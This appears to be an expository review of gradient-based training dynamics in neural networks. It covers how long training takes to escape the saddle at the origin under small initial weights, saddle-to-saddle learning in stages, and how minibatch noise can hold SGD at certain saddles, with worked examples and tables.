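Training with very small initial weights starts next to the saddle at the origin, where every weight is zero. How long it stays there depends mainly on how many layers start small. If r layers start with weights of size ε, the escape time hardly depends on ε when r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Rawal and DeWeese proved this for deep networks with smooth activation functions. The usual random initialisations avoid the delay as long as the network's width keeps up with its depth.

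### Why depth makes the gradient tiny

A network passes its input through one layer of weights after another, so small weights shrink the signal at every layer. In a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, dividing all the weights by 10 divides the output by 10ᴰ. Each layer's gradient contains the weights of all the other layers, so near the origin the same change divides it by 10ᴰ⁻¹.

In the chain of D weights with target 1, the slope for each weight is close to minus the product of the other weights while that product is small. If every weight is 0.01, the slope is about 0.01 in size when D = 2, 0.0001 when D = 3 and 10⁻¹⁰ when D = 6. All three starting points lie within 0.025 of the origin. With three or more weights, the Hessian at the origin is zero, so the weights do not grow exponentially as they do near a strict saddle.

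### The wait in a chain

The escape time of the chain follows from a short calculation, which Rawal and DeWeese use to introduce their theorem. Let the input x have variance 1, let y be the target, and let Γ be the average of xy, which measures the linear correlation between inputs and targets. The first r weights all start at ε. The remaining weights are of ordinary size, and κ is their product, which the calculation treats as fixed. The small weights receive identical gradients, so they stay equal. If w is their common value, the output is κwʳx, and gradient flow on half the squared error gives

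dw/dt = κ(Γ − κwʳ)w^(r−1)

While w is small, κwʳ is negligible next to Γ, which leaves

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1)

Dividing by w^(r−1) and integrating from ε up to a threshold θ gives the escape time:

- for r = 1, (θ − ε)/(κΓ);
- for r = 2, ln(θ/ε)/(κΓ);
- for r of 3 or more, (ε^−(r−2) − θ^−(r−2))/((r−2)κΓ).

With κΓ = 1 and θ = 0.1, the times are:

| Small layers r | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
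|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 90 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 4,950 | 499,950 | about 50 million |

Dividing these times by the learning rate gives the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, escape takes about 9,900 steps with three small layers and about 5 million with four. The latter is about 50 times as long as the 98,000-step language model runs mentioned at the start.

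With three or more small layers, the weights stay close to their starting size for most of the wait. With r = 4 and ε = 0.001, growing from 0.001 to 0.002 takes 375,000 of the 499,950 units of time. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. The exact threshold therefore matters little, and doubling it to 0.2 with r = 3 lengthens the wait only from 990 to 995. With r = 2, however, every doubling of the weights takes the same time, about 0.7.

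Treating κ as fixed is a good approximation because a remaining weight near 1 changes by only about θ²/2, or 0.005, by the time the small weights reach 0.1.

*Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) gives an exactly solvable example in which the delay grows logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. The loss is (w₁² − 4)² + (w₂² − 1)², and both weights start at δ/√2. By the exact solution, w₁ gets halfway to its final value of 2 after a time of about 0.46 if δ = 10⁻³ and 0.89 if δ = 10⁻⁶, so making the initial weights a thousand times smaller less than doubles the time.

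### Networks with activation functions

Rawal and DeWeese's theorem, released in May 2026 and revised in September, covers fully connected networks of any depth, without biases and with a single output. The activation function must be smooth, with value zero and positive slope at zero, conditions that tanh, GELU and SiLU meet. The theorem assumes training by gradient flow on the squared loss. For inputs with several components, Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the target times the input, and it must be above zero.

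At the start, each of the first r layers must shrink the signal by a factor of order ε, the later layers must roughly preserve its size, and the output must correlate positively with the linear part of the target. Reversing the sign of all the output weights reverses that correlation, so about half of random starts drawn from a symmetric distribution fail the last condition. In a chain, the starts that fail it are those where the product of the weights has the wrong sign and must pass through zero.

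Under these assumptions, the escape time is

- of order 1/Γ for r = 1;
- of order (1/Γ) log(1/ε) for r = 2;
- of order (1/Γ) ε^−(r−2) for r of 3 or more.

Total depth does not affect the exponent. A ten-layer network with two small layers escapes in logarithmic time, while a three-layer network whose layers are all small takes time of order 1/ε. Depth, width and the activation function do affect the constant factor, which the theorem does not specify and which can be large. For example, GELU has a slope of ½ at zero, so each hidden layer halves a weak signal unless larger weights compensate.

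The proof has to show that the small layers grow together, as the equal weights of the chain do. In a linear or ReLU network this follows from a conservation law: gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers constant. Rawal and DeWeese derived what replaces it for other activation functions. The difference changes at a rate proportional to an average that contains

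φ(z) = zσ′(z) − σ(z)

where σ is the activation function and z is the input to a unit. For tanh, φ(z) is about −⅔z³ when z is small. At z = 0.01 it is about −7 × 10⁻⁷, so near the origin the difference between layer norms is almost constant. The rest of the argument is a feedback loop. The correlation between output and target makes the first layer grow, and a larger first layer makes the correlation grow faster.

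The formula was tested by simulating gradient flow on finite networks, with r from 1 to 6 and twelve random starts for each setting. For each r, the unknown constant was fitted at the smallest ε and used to predict the escape times at the larger values, and the predictions agreed closely with the simulations. With r = 4, the fitted constant for tanh, GELU and SiLU changed by about 1% as ε rose from 12% to 27% of the threshold, and by just under 10% when ε reached 60% of it.

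A further test used images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inputs, with Γ computed directly from the training set. A constant fitted on a single MNIST setting predicted the other escape times on both data sets. For targets made from the class labels, refitting the constant on one MNIST setting gave equally close predictions. The predictions also held under ordinary gradient descent and minibatch SGD, which the theorem does not cover.

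### Several features, or no linear correlation

A target can contain several features, each a nonlinear function of the input along its own direction. Rawal and DeWeese showed that a network with a single output learns the linear parts of all these features together as it leaves the saddle. Close to the origin the network is nearly linear, and gradient flow pushes it along only one direction, that of E[yx].

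Suppose the inputs have equal variance in every direction and the target contains two features with perpendicular directions and strengths 3 and 1. The output's correlations with the two features grow in the fixed ratio 3 to 1. Γ is proportional to √(3² + 1²) = √10, so the weaker feature shortens the wait by about 5% compared with the stronger one alone. The theory covers only this first escape, not when the network learns the nonlinear parts. A network with several outputs can also have several directions that grow at different speeds.

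Features can also cancel. If two equally strong features point 170 degrees apart, Γ is about 11 times smaller than if they were aligned, and the escape takes about 11 times longer. In simulations that varied the angle between two features, escape times grew by the factor predicted from Γ. Across 18 settings, predictions from Γ were off by 0.8% on average. Formulas that summed the features' strengths and ignored their angles were off by 38% to 49%.

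In the extreme case, Γ is zero and the theorem does not apply. Rawal and DeWeese note only that any escape would then come from higher-order terms and follow a different timescale. A simple example is the target x² − 1, where x is symmetric around zero with variance 1. The chain equation becomes

dw/dt = −κ²w^(2r−1)

so the weights shrink towards zero, which is the best a linear network can do. A tanh network without biases cannot do better either. Its output changes sign when the input does, so it never correlates with x² − 1, and the origin is a global minimum.

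A GELU network can escape because GELU is about 0.5z + 0.4z² near zero. With one hidden layer, the squared term lets a neuron with incoming weight u and outgoing weight a change the loss by an amount proportional to au². If the initial weights have size ε, a neuron that grows takes time of order 1/ε, because au² has three small factors. If the target had a linear part, the leading change would be proportional to au, which has two, and growth would take time of order log(1/ε).

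### Linear and ReLU networks when every layer is small

For deep linear networks, Jacot, Ged and colleagues had earlier found, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), that gradient flow from Gaussian weights multiplied by a small number ε has an escape time of order log(1/ε) for two layers and ε^−(D−2) for D layers. This matches the newer law with r = D.

In their argument, the exponent comes from how the loss scales near the origin, where multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the varying part of the loss by cᴰ. A run that starts ten times closer to the origin therefore follows the same path at a tenth of the size and takes 10^(D−2) times as long.

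According to Jacot and colleagues, the network leaves the origin as if it had one unit per layer, so every weight matrix has rank one and carries a single signal, the strongest mode in the data. They proved this with probability one for up to three layers. For deeper networks they guaranteed it only with probability ½, because they could not rule out runs getting stuck at other degenerate saddles connected to the origin. They conjectured that this never happens.

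ReLU networks need a different treatment, because their loss has no Hessian at the origin and the smoothness assumption of Rawal and DeWeese fails. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, replaced the eigenvectors of the Hessian with escape directions. Let L₀ be the leading part of the loss near the origin. An escape direction is a setting ρ of all the weights, with squared length D, for which

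∇L₀(ρ) = −sρ, with s > 0

The number s is the escape speed. If the weights equal cρ, gradient flow moves them straight outwards at the rate dc/dt = s·c^(D−1). This is the chain equation with all D layers small and κΓ replaced by s, so the escape times have the same form.

A random start does not lie on an escape direction, but the weights turn towards one before they grow much. Kumar and Haupt (2025) state this in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* for a class of networks that includes ReLU networks. Weights initialised at scale ε stay at that scale for a time proportional to ε^−(D−2) while their direction converges, although from some starts they shrink almost to zero instead. Here D is the power for which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^D, and it can exceed the number of layers. A network with one hidden layer of squared ReLU units has two layers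 but D = 3, so its weights stay at scale ε for a time of order 1/ε.

Bantzis and colleagues proved that the greatest escape speed never falls as the network gets deeper. They also proved that in the fastest escape direction, layers far from the input have almost rank one. In layer ℓ, the share of the squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

8b/(√ℓ − b)

where b is a constant that depends on the data and the speed. A share can never exceed 1, so this bound is informative only for ℓ above 81b².

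The early layers can have rank above one. Bantzis and colleagues give an example with a three-layer network and eight points evenly spaced on a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1. The best escape direction with only rank-one layers has speed √2 − 1, or about 0.41, while one whose first layer has rank two reaches 0.5. In their runs, wider networks found a faster direction of this kind more often. For this data set and a speed of 0.5, b is about 38, so the bound would begin to constrain the network only around layer 115,000.

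The evidence for ordinary depths comes from experiments. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network with 1,000 units per hidden layer on MNIST, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.001. After the first escape, each layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6.

These runs do not measure the escape time, because the learning rate was proportional to 1/‖w‖⁴, where ‖w‖ is the length of the whole weight vector. Near the origin of a six-layer network, the gradient scales as ‖w‖⁵, so under this schedule the weights grow exponentially and the escape time no longer follows a power law in the initial weight size.

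It is also not known whether training finds the fastest direction. Finding it is NP-hard in the worst case, even for networks with one hidden layer. A slower direction would lengthen the escape time without changing its exponent.

### Are standard initial weights small?

Xavier initialisation gives the weights of a hidden layer with n units a variance of about 1/n, which keeps the signal the same size on average. This does not count as a small initialisation. At a width of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 0.032, or 32 times that of the MNIST experiment. If the learning rate is constant, making the weights in each of six layers 32 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation lengthens the escape by a factor of about 32⁴, or a million.

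Jacot and colleagues gave every weight in a linear network an initial variance of n^−γ and let the width n grow. For γ above 1, the starting point gets closer to a saddle and stays a fixed distance from the nearest global minimum. With γ = 2, for example, a network 100 times wider starts 10 times closer to a saddle. For γ below 1, the starting point moves away from the saddles and towards a global minimum, and training enters the lazy regime. Xavier initialisation corresponds to the boundary, γ = 1, where both distances stay about constant.

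They also trained networks with four layers and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. With γ above 1, the plateaus lengthened as the networks got wider, and with γ below 1 they disappeared. With γ = 1 the loss still showed a plateau, but it did not lengthen from width 100 to width 1,000.

*Vanishing Curvature and the Power of Adaptive Methods* (Orvieto, Kohler and colleagues, 2021) showed that standard initial weights can still leave a network on a plateau if it is deeper than it is wide. Xavier initialisation preserves the average squared size of the signal, but in a narrow deep network a few rare draws with huge signals dominate that average. In a chain like those Shamir studied, with uniformly distributed weights, each layer shrinks the typical signal to about 0.64 of its previous size, leaving 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the original after 64 layers. The second derivatives shrink as well, so the starting point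 resembles a very flat saddle. In ReLU networks whose width was the square root of their depth, the gradient and the curvature both vanished as depth increased.

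## Does training move from one saddle to the next?

Training from small initial weights can move from one saddle to the next, learning something new at each move. The loss then has long flat stretches separated by sudden drops. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They have proved it for whole training runs only in a few simple networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks with activation functions, the evidence about what follows the first escape comes from simulations and informal arguments.

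### Why a linear network learns in stages

The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. Assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that each has an average square of 1. Let C be the average of yxᵀ, the matrix of correlations between the targets y and the inputs x. Half the mean squared error is then ½‖W₂W₁ − C‖², up to a constant, and gradient flow gives

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

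dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

The singular value decomposition splits C into the modes described earlier. Each mode links an input pattern q to an output pattern p, and its strength τ is a singular value of C. While the weights are tiny, W₂W₁ is negligible next to C. For any hidden unit, let a be the part of its outgoing weights along p, and b the part of its incoming weights along q. Then

da/dt = τb and db/dt = τa

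so a + b grows like e^(τt) and a − b shrinks like e^(−τt). Every mode grows exponentially from the start, and stronger modes grow faster.

If the weights start at size ε, the strongest mode reaches size 1 when e^(τ₁t) is about 1/ε. Zhang and colleagues proved, for these simplified equations, that a mode of strength τ₂ has by then reached only about ε^(1−τ₂/τ₁). With strengths 3 and 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the weaker mode is still at about 0.002. All hidden units grow fastest along the strongest mode, so both weight matrices are nearly rank one.

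The growth stops once the network fits the mode. Let m be the amount of the mode in W₂W₁. When a and b are equal in every unit,

dm/dt = 2m(τ − m)

so m grows exponentially at first and then levels off at τ. The fitted mode then disappears from C − W₂W₁, leaving only the weaker modes, which are still small. The loss stays flat until the next one becomes large.

During this flat stretch, the network is close to one of the strict saddles described earlier, where it fits the strongest modes of the target and omits the rest. The most negative Hessian eigenvalue at that saddle is −τ, where τ is the strength of the strongest omitted mode.

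### When each mode switches on

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, give the timing exactly in the limit of small weights. In their setting, W₂ starts at zero and the hidden units' incoming weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, each with length √(2ρ). They measure time on a clock s, with t = s·ln(1/ρ). As ρ goes to zero, the network at time s fits every mode with τ > 1/(2s) completely and the others not at all, as long as it has enough hidden units. A mode of strength τ therefore switches on at

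s = 1/(2τ)

The factor of 2 appears because ρ is proportional to the square of the weight vectors' initial length, ε = √(2ρ). For small ε, ln(1/ρ) ≈ 2 ln(1/ε), so the mode switches on at t ≈ ln(1/ε)/τ. This agrees with the growth rate above and with the logarithmic wait for two small layers in the previous section.

Suppose C has singular values 3, 1 and 0.5. The loss starts at ½(9 + 1 + 0.25) = 5.125, apart from the constant.

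| Mode | s | t if ρ = 10⁻⁸ | t if ρ = 10⁻¹⁶ | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 0 |

By the equation for m, a mode takes about 4.6/τ to grow from 1% to 99% of its strength, so the three drops last about 1.5, 4.6 and 9.2 units of time. These times don't depend on ρ, and only the flat stretches get longer as the initial weights shrink. The flat stretch between the second and third drops lasts about 2 units of time with ρ = 10⁻⁸ and about 11 with ρ = 10⁻¹⁶.

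In the function of Du and colleagues, each saddle took longer to escape than the last, because the coordinate needed for the next escape shrank while gradient descent was near the current saddle. Here the weaker modes keep growing while the network is near a saddle. With ρ = 10⁻⁸, the weights along the mode of strength 1 have grown about 22-fold by the time the mode of strength 3 switches on, so the second escape takes 6.1 instead of 9.2. The weakest mode determines the total time, however many saddles come before it.

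### Progress that the loss does not show

Martin and colleagues also found that the network's directions are set well before the loss moves. In the example, the squared error in the direction of the strongest mode shrinks at least as fast as e^(−4t), where 4 is twice the gap between strengths 3 and 1. At t = 2, that factor is about 0.0003, but the loss has fallen by only about 0.002 out of 5.125. Someone watching only the loss would miss this and could change the learning rate at a bad moment.

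The staircase can also be hard to see when there are many modes. If their strengths are close together, the drops overlap and the loss falls smoothly. In the limit of very large networks, Martin and colleagues show that the separate jumps merge into a front that moves steadily down the list of singular values. Training can therefore pass near saddles even when the loss curve is smooth.

Their results depend on uncorrelated inputs, two layers and the special initialisation. With correlated inputs, the order of learning may depend on the path that training takes.

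### Complete proofs with correlated inputs

For a diagonal linear network, the whole sequence of saddles is known even when the inputs are correlated. This network computes Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ, so each input has its own pair of weights and its own coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Pesme and Flammarion worked out the limit of gradient flow for small initial weights in 2023. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, write it as a short algorithm. Starting from zero coefficients, it works as follows:

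1. Keep a running total for each input, starting at 0. It changes at a rate equal to the correlation between that input and the current error (target minus output). Time is in units of ln(1/ε).
2. When a total reaches 1 or −1, allow that input a coefficient with the same sign.
3. Refit the allowed coefficients by least squares, keeping their signs, and return to step 1.

For example, take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the target be x₁ − 0.5x₂. The target's correlations with the inputs are 0.6 and 0.3. The total for x₁ reaches 1 at time 1.67, when the total for x₂ is 0.5. The best fit using x₁ alone has coefficient 0.6, which leaves an error whose correlation with x₂ is −0.18. The total for x₂ therefore reverses and takes another 8.3 units of time to fall from 0.5 to −1, so the network doesn't learn the second coefficient until time 10. The wait at the first saddle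 did lengthen the second wait here, because the total for x₂ had started to grow with the wrong sign.

The refit can also set a coefficient back to zero, so a step does not always make the network more complex. The theorem requires the inputs to have no exceptional linear dependencies.

### Hierarchical targets and two ReLU neurons

In networks with activation functions, the order depends on the structure of the target. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, measure this structure with a number called the leap. For inputs that are each 1 or −1, the leap is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the target introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 1, because each term adds one new input. The target x₁x₂x₃ alone has leap 3.

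They conjecture that, for targets that depend on only a few of n inputs, training time grows like n^max(leap, 2), up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 inputs, this expression is about a million for the first target and a billion for the second. They prove a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer learning a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, and show that training finds the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from saddle to saddle. The proof needs technical assumptions about how SGD runs.

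In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a smaller problem without such changes to the training method. The target is the sum of two ReLU neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at most 90 degrees apart. A network of the same form is trained by gradient flow on unlimited Gaussian inputs. They prove that every critical point at which both neurons have non-zero weights is either a global minimum or a strict saddle.

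From a small start, both neurons first turn towards the bisector, the direction halfway between the two target neurons. They turn quickly because their turning speed is inversely proportional to their length. Both neurons then grow until their lengths add up to a fixed total. When the targets are 90 degrees apart, this total is about 1.51, and the loss has fallen from 0.66 to 0.09. The two neurons now act as a single neuron, and training is near a saddle.

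These saddles form a line, with one for each way of dividing the total length between the neurons. On the bisector, both neurons grow at the same rate, so any difference in their initial lengths persists. Li and colleagues therefore assume a balanced start, in which the longer neuron is at most a fixed multiple of the shorter one. If the start is also small enough, and neither neuron points almost directly away from the bisector, training comes close to the saddle where the neurons are identical. A small Gaussian start meets these conditions with probability approaching one as the number of inputs grows.

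The neurons then separate. For a 90-degree angle, their separation towards the two target neurons grows like e^(0.60t), while separation in directions unrelated to the target grows only like e^(0.30t). Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start. They also proved that the time to separate is logarithmic in the number of inputs, but under extra conditions that a random start meets only some of the time. No one has yet proved a time bound that holds for most random starts. In their simulations, the time grew as about half the logarithm of the number of inputs, as the theorem predicts, so 100 times as many inputs added about 2.3 units of time.

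### Neurons that wake up in turn

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, propose one procedure for predicting the stages in many networks with one hidden layer. It divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and alternates between two steps:

- **Flat stretch.** The active neurons stay still. Each dormant neuron turns, independently of the others, towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error. Its weights grow slowly, and the first neuron to reach length 1 becomes active.
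- **Drop.** The active neurons lower the loss together until they reach a critical point. This changes the remaining error, and the next flat stretch begins.

The procedure works because a very short neuron changes direction much faster than it grows, so it adds almost nothing to the network's output while it turns. The waiting times follow the laws of the previous section, but they depend on the number of small factors in a neuron's output instead of the number of small layers.

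Kunin and colleagues proved that, for diagonal linear networks, the procedure gives the same saddles and times as Pesme and Flammarion's result. For ordinary linear networks, they conjectured a formula for the size and timing of every drop, which matched simulations with both simple and more complicated input correlations. They also trained a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, to do linear regression from examples in its input. It learned one principal component (a direction in which the inputs vary) at a time, starting with the one with the largest variance, at close to the times the procedure predicted.

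Their most detailed test is addition modulo 20, in which the sum wraps round to zero at 20. The network had 18 neurons that square their inputs. Each number was represented by a shifted copy of a wave pattern made of three frequencies with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the frequencies from strongest to weakest, and its neurons ended in groups with one frequency each. By their formula, the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The networks they tested are small, and there is still no general proof that the procedure matches gradient flow.

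### One account for several architectures

Zhang and colleagues explain why the stages go from simple to complex. They build on the fact that a wide network has critical points where it computes the same function as a narrower network. Training also tends to stay close to sets of weights that make the network narrow. Identical neurons stay identical during training, and a neuron whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero. In ReLU networks, two neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. In linear networks, any linear relation between the units' weights persists.

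A network with 100 units may behave on such a set as if it had only one or two. A small step off a saddle can put the network on a set with one more effective unit, and following that set leads to a saddle with that effective width. Early in training, the network therefore computes a function that a few units could compute. This tendency to learn simple functions first is called simplicity bias. Depending on the architecture, a simple function is one with low rank, few ReLU kinks, few convolutional kernels (small filters that image networks slide across a picture) or few attention heads (units that combine information from different positions in a text).

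Two mechanisms keep training close to these sets. In linear networks, the mechanism depends on the data, because all units grow along the strongest mode. If two modes are equally strong, the network learns them together and one of the plateaus disappears. In networks whose units square their weights, and in simplified attention layers, the mechanism depends on the initialisation. A unit's growth rate there is roughly proportional to the square of its size, so small initial differences become large. For example, if two units follow dw/dt = w² and start at 0.0011 and 0.001, the second is still at about 0.011 when the first reaches 1.

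The experiments testing this used six types of network: linear, ReLU and quadratic networks, linear and ReLU convolutional networks, and a linear attention layer. In each, the loss plateaued midway through training, when a single unit could have computed the network's output, and training ended at a solution that needed two units. During the plateau, the weights of the linear networks lay along a single line. In the ReLU networks, the weights lay along one ray, and then along two. In the quadratic and attention networks, one unit was large and the rest were near zero until a second one grew. These small examples show the pattern clearly but don't measure how common it is in practice. The theorems about critical points and persistent relations are general, but the argument that training moves from one saddle to the next is heuristic.

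### Where the stages blur and the proofs stop

Larger initial weights make the stages overlap. In the example with modes of strength 3, 1 and 0.5, if the incoming weight vectors start with length 0.1, so that ρ = 0.005, the two weaker modes reach 1% of their strength before the strongest reaches 99%, and the loss has no flat stretch between drops.

*Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) compares large and small initial weights. If the weights all start at a large value α and data is plentiful, every coefficient approaches its target at the same rate, e^(−α²t), with no stages. This is the lazy regime. If α is small, the loss first stays flat, and then the network learns the coefficients one by one over a time of order ln(1/α). These timescales come from a heuristic argument, but simulations agreed with them. Standard initial weights usually lie between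 these extremes, so the theory does not predict clear stages in ordinary training.

Nobody has proved that a deep network with activation functions goes from saddle to saddle for a whole run. The results of Bantzis and colleagues for deep ReLU networks cover the first escape and only suggest that later saddles follow. For a class of deep networks that includes ReLU networks, Kumar and Haupt study later saddles where some neurons have zero weights. They proved that a run starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time while its small weights settle on a direction. In their experiments, training then went close to another saddle where some neurons still had zero weights, but they could not prove this.

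*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) explains that such proofs are hard because, even with one hidden layer, there is no general quantity that stays fixed throughout training and could be used to track what the network learns. Most proofs therefore assume special data, such as nearly perpendicular inputs. The paper avoids this assumption by replacing the early dynamics with a simpler function of the data, but it does not determine exactly which features the network learns.

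Most of these results are also for gradient flow. Later sections cover optimisers such as Muon and how minibatch noise affects the stages.

### What is left if training stops early

If training stops during a flat stretch, the network is simpler than its size allows. In the example with ρ = 10⁻⁸, stopping at t = 12 leaves the modes of strength 3 and 1 within 1% of their targets, and the mode of strength 0.5 at about 0.2% of its target. The network is then almost exactly rank two, even if it has hundreds of hidden units. Martin and colleagues therefore describe training time as a limit on rank.

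This helps if the omitted parts are noise. Declèves and colleagues studied diagonal networks that start from pretrained weights, when only a few inputs matter and the data is noisy. They proved that, with enough examples and a strong enough signal, training finds all the relevant inputs before it adds any new irrelevant ones. They also give a gradient-based rule for when to stop. Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that smaller initial weights gave better predictions on such problems, even when training ran to the end, but the loss converged more slowly.

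It hurts if the omitted parts matter. In the example, the network hasn't learned the weakest mode, which is a real part of the target. A bias towards simple functions can also persist in fully trained networks. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes tests on data where a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. Randomising the complex features did not affect the trained networks' accuracy, but randomising the simple one reduced it to chance. This held for several architectures, on both artificial data and images. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics may explain this, since little error is left to make other neurons grow once the simple feature fits the data. However, the tests did not check whether training passed near saddles.

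## Can minibatch noise trap training at a saddle?

Minibatch noise can hold SGD at a saddle that gradient descent without noise would leave. This happens at saddles where the noise fades as the weights approach the saddle, if the learning rate stays above a threshold that depends on the data. Researchers have produced such traps in small networks and found signs of them in an image classifier trained with many wrong labels. With small learning rates or large minibatches, the noise mostly changes how long training takes.

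### Noise that fades near the saddle

The earlier estimate of how noise speeds up escape assumed the noise has the same strength σ everywhere near the saddle. But at saddles created by symmetry, the noise along the escape directions is zero.

*Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* calls saddles where the minibatch noise vanishes Type-II and saddles where it persists Type-I. A ReLU neuron whose outgoing weight is zero can be at either kind. If its incoming weights are not zero, the saddle is Type-I, because the gradient of the outgoing weight differs between examples and the noise moves it. If the incoming weights are also zero, the saddle is Type-II, because the neuron's gradient is zero on every example. In a test on a ReLU network, every run began to leave a Type-I saddle at once, while runs at a Type-II saddle took much longer to start.

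The two-weight network shows what happens close to a Type-II saddle. For a training example with input x and target y, one step of SGD near the origin is

w₁ ← w₁ + ηxy·w₂

w₂ ← w₂ + ηxy·w₁

The escape direction is the one where both weights move together, so let z = w₁ + w₂. Adding the two lines gives z ← (1 + ηxy)z. If h = −xy is the curvature along that direction for this one example, the step becomes

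z ← (1 − ηh)z

Minibatch noise changes the factor that multiplies z but adds nothing to z. A run at z = 0 therefore stays there, and a run close to zero can move only a little at each step.

### When the noise wins

After t steps, the distance |z| equals its starting value times the product of t random factors |1 − ηh|. The logarithm of that product is a sum of t independent terms, so by the law of large numbers it is close to t times the average of log|1 − ηh|. If

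E[log|1 − ηh|] < 0

the distance shrinks exponentially, and the chance that the run is further from the saddle than any fixed distance goes to zero. The run then converges to the saddle in probability. If the average is positive, the run moves away. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves that this criterion is exact for any distribution of h when there is a single direction.

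For small η, log|1 − ηh| is about −ηh − ½η²h², so the criterion becomes roughly

η > −2E[h]/E[h²]

At a strict saddle E[h] is negative, so the right-hand side is positive. Weak average downward curvature and large differences between examples both lower the threshold.

Suppose h is 1 or −1.2 with equal odds, as when the data has one example with xy = −1 and another with xy = 1.2. The average curvature is −0.1, so descent without noise multiplies the distance by 1 + 0.1η at each step and leaves at every learning rate. Under SGD, a typical run draws the two values equally often, and each pair of steps multiplies the distance by

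|(1 − η)(1 + 1.2η)| = |1 + 0.2η − 1.2η²|

This is below 1 when η is between 0.167 and 1.377. The range follows from a formula in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021). The approximate threshold is 0.164. The table gives the distance after 100 steps as a multiple of the starting distance.

| η | The two factors | Typical SGD run | Descent without noise |
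|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 and 1.12 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.167 | 0.83 and 1.2 | 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.6 | 0.000014 | 130 |
| 1 | 0 and 2.2 | 0 | 14,000 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 and 2.8 | 20 million | 1.2 million |

Above 1.377 the steps overshoot so far that the distance grows again. Steps that large can also drive SGD out of a minimum. In the two-weight network, the difference w₁ − w₂ must also shrink, which it does for η below 1.21. The origin therefore traps training for η between 0.167 and 1.21. Averaging over four examples per step instead of one raises the lower limit to about 0.62, because the curvature varies less between steps.

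Lowering the learning rate removes the trap, but escape can still be slow. The typical growth rate is highest at about η = −E[h]/E[h²], where the logarithm of the distance grows by about E[h]²/(2E[h²]) per step. In the example this is 0.004, so the distance takes about 3,300 steps to grow from 10⁻⁶ to 1, compared with 145 steps without noise at η = 1. If the values of h are 1 and −1.02, the average curvature is ten times weaker, and the typical escape takes at least 280,000 steps at any learning rate up to 1. Ziyin and co-authors proved that escape can be arbitrarily slow in such examples.

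### Why the average distance misleads

With η = 0.5, the two factors average 1.05, the same as the factor for descent without noise. The average distance from the saddle over many runs therefore grows about 130-fold in 100 steps, while a typical run ends about 70,000 times closer to the saddle than it started. Only about 3% of runs are further away after 100 steps than at the start, and after 1,000 steps fewer than one in a billion are. These few runs drew the factor 1.6 unusually often and moved so far away that they account for most of the average.

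With η = 1, a run lands exactly on the saddle the first time it draws h = 1. After 20 steps, fewer than one run in a million is still off the saddle, but those runs are about 7 million times as far from it as they started, so the average distance over all runs has grown 6.7-fold.

Averages of the squared distance or of the loss are misleading in the same way. When the noise shrinks with z, the formula for the expected value of z² in the section on escape is still correct, but it no longer describes a typical run. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the guarantee of Ge and colleagues does not apply either, because it requires noise of bounded size and an added push that persists at the saddle.

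### Several directions at once

Most saddles have more than one direction around them, so 1 − ηh becomes a random matrix. The outcome then depends on the Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average growth per step of the logarithm of the distance to the saddle. If the exponent is negative, SGD on the quadratic approximation of the loss converges to the saddle from every starting point. The exponent rarely has a formula, but a simulation can estimate it.

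Noise in many directions makes a trap less likely. A random push along the line to the saddle lowers the logarithm of the distance on average, but a sideways push raises it. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, calculate the net effect when the noise is equally strong in every direction around the saddle. The two effects cancel in two dimensions, and in three or more the noise pushes outward on average. A trap in high dimensions therefore needs either noise concentrated in a few directions or an inward pull from upward curvature or weight decay.

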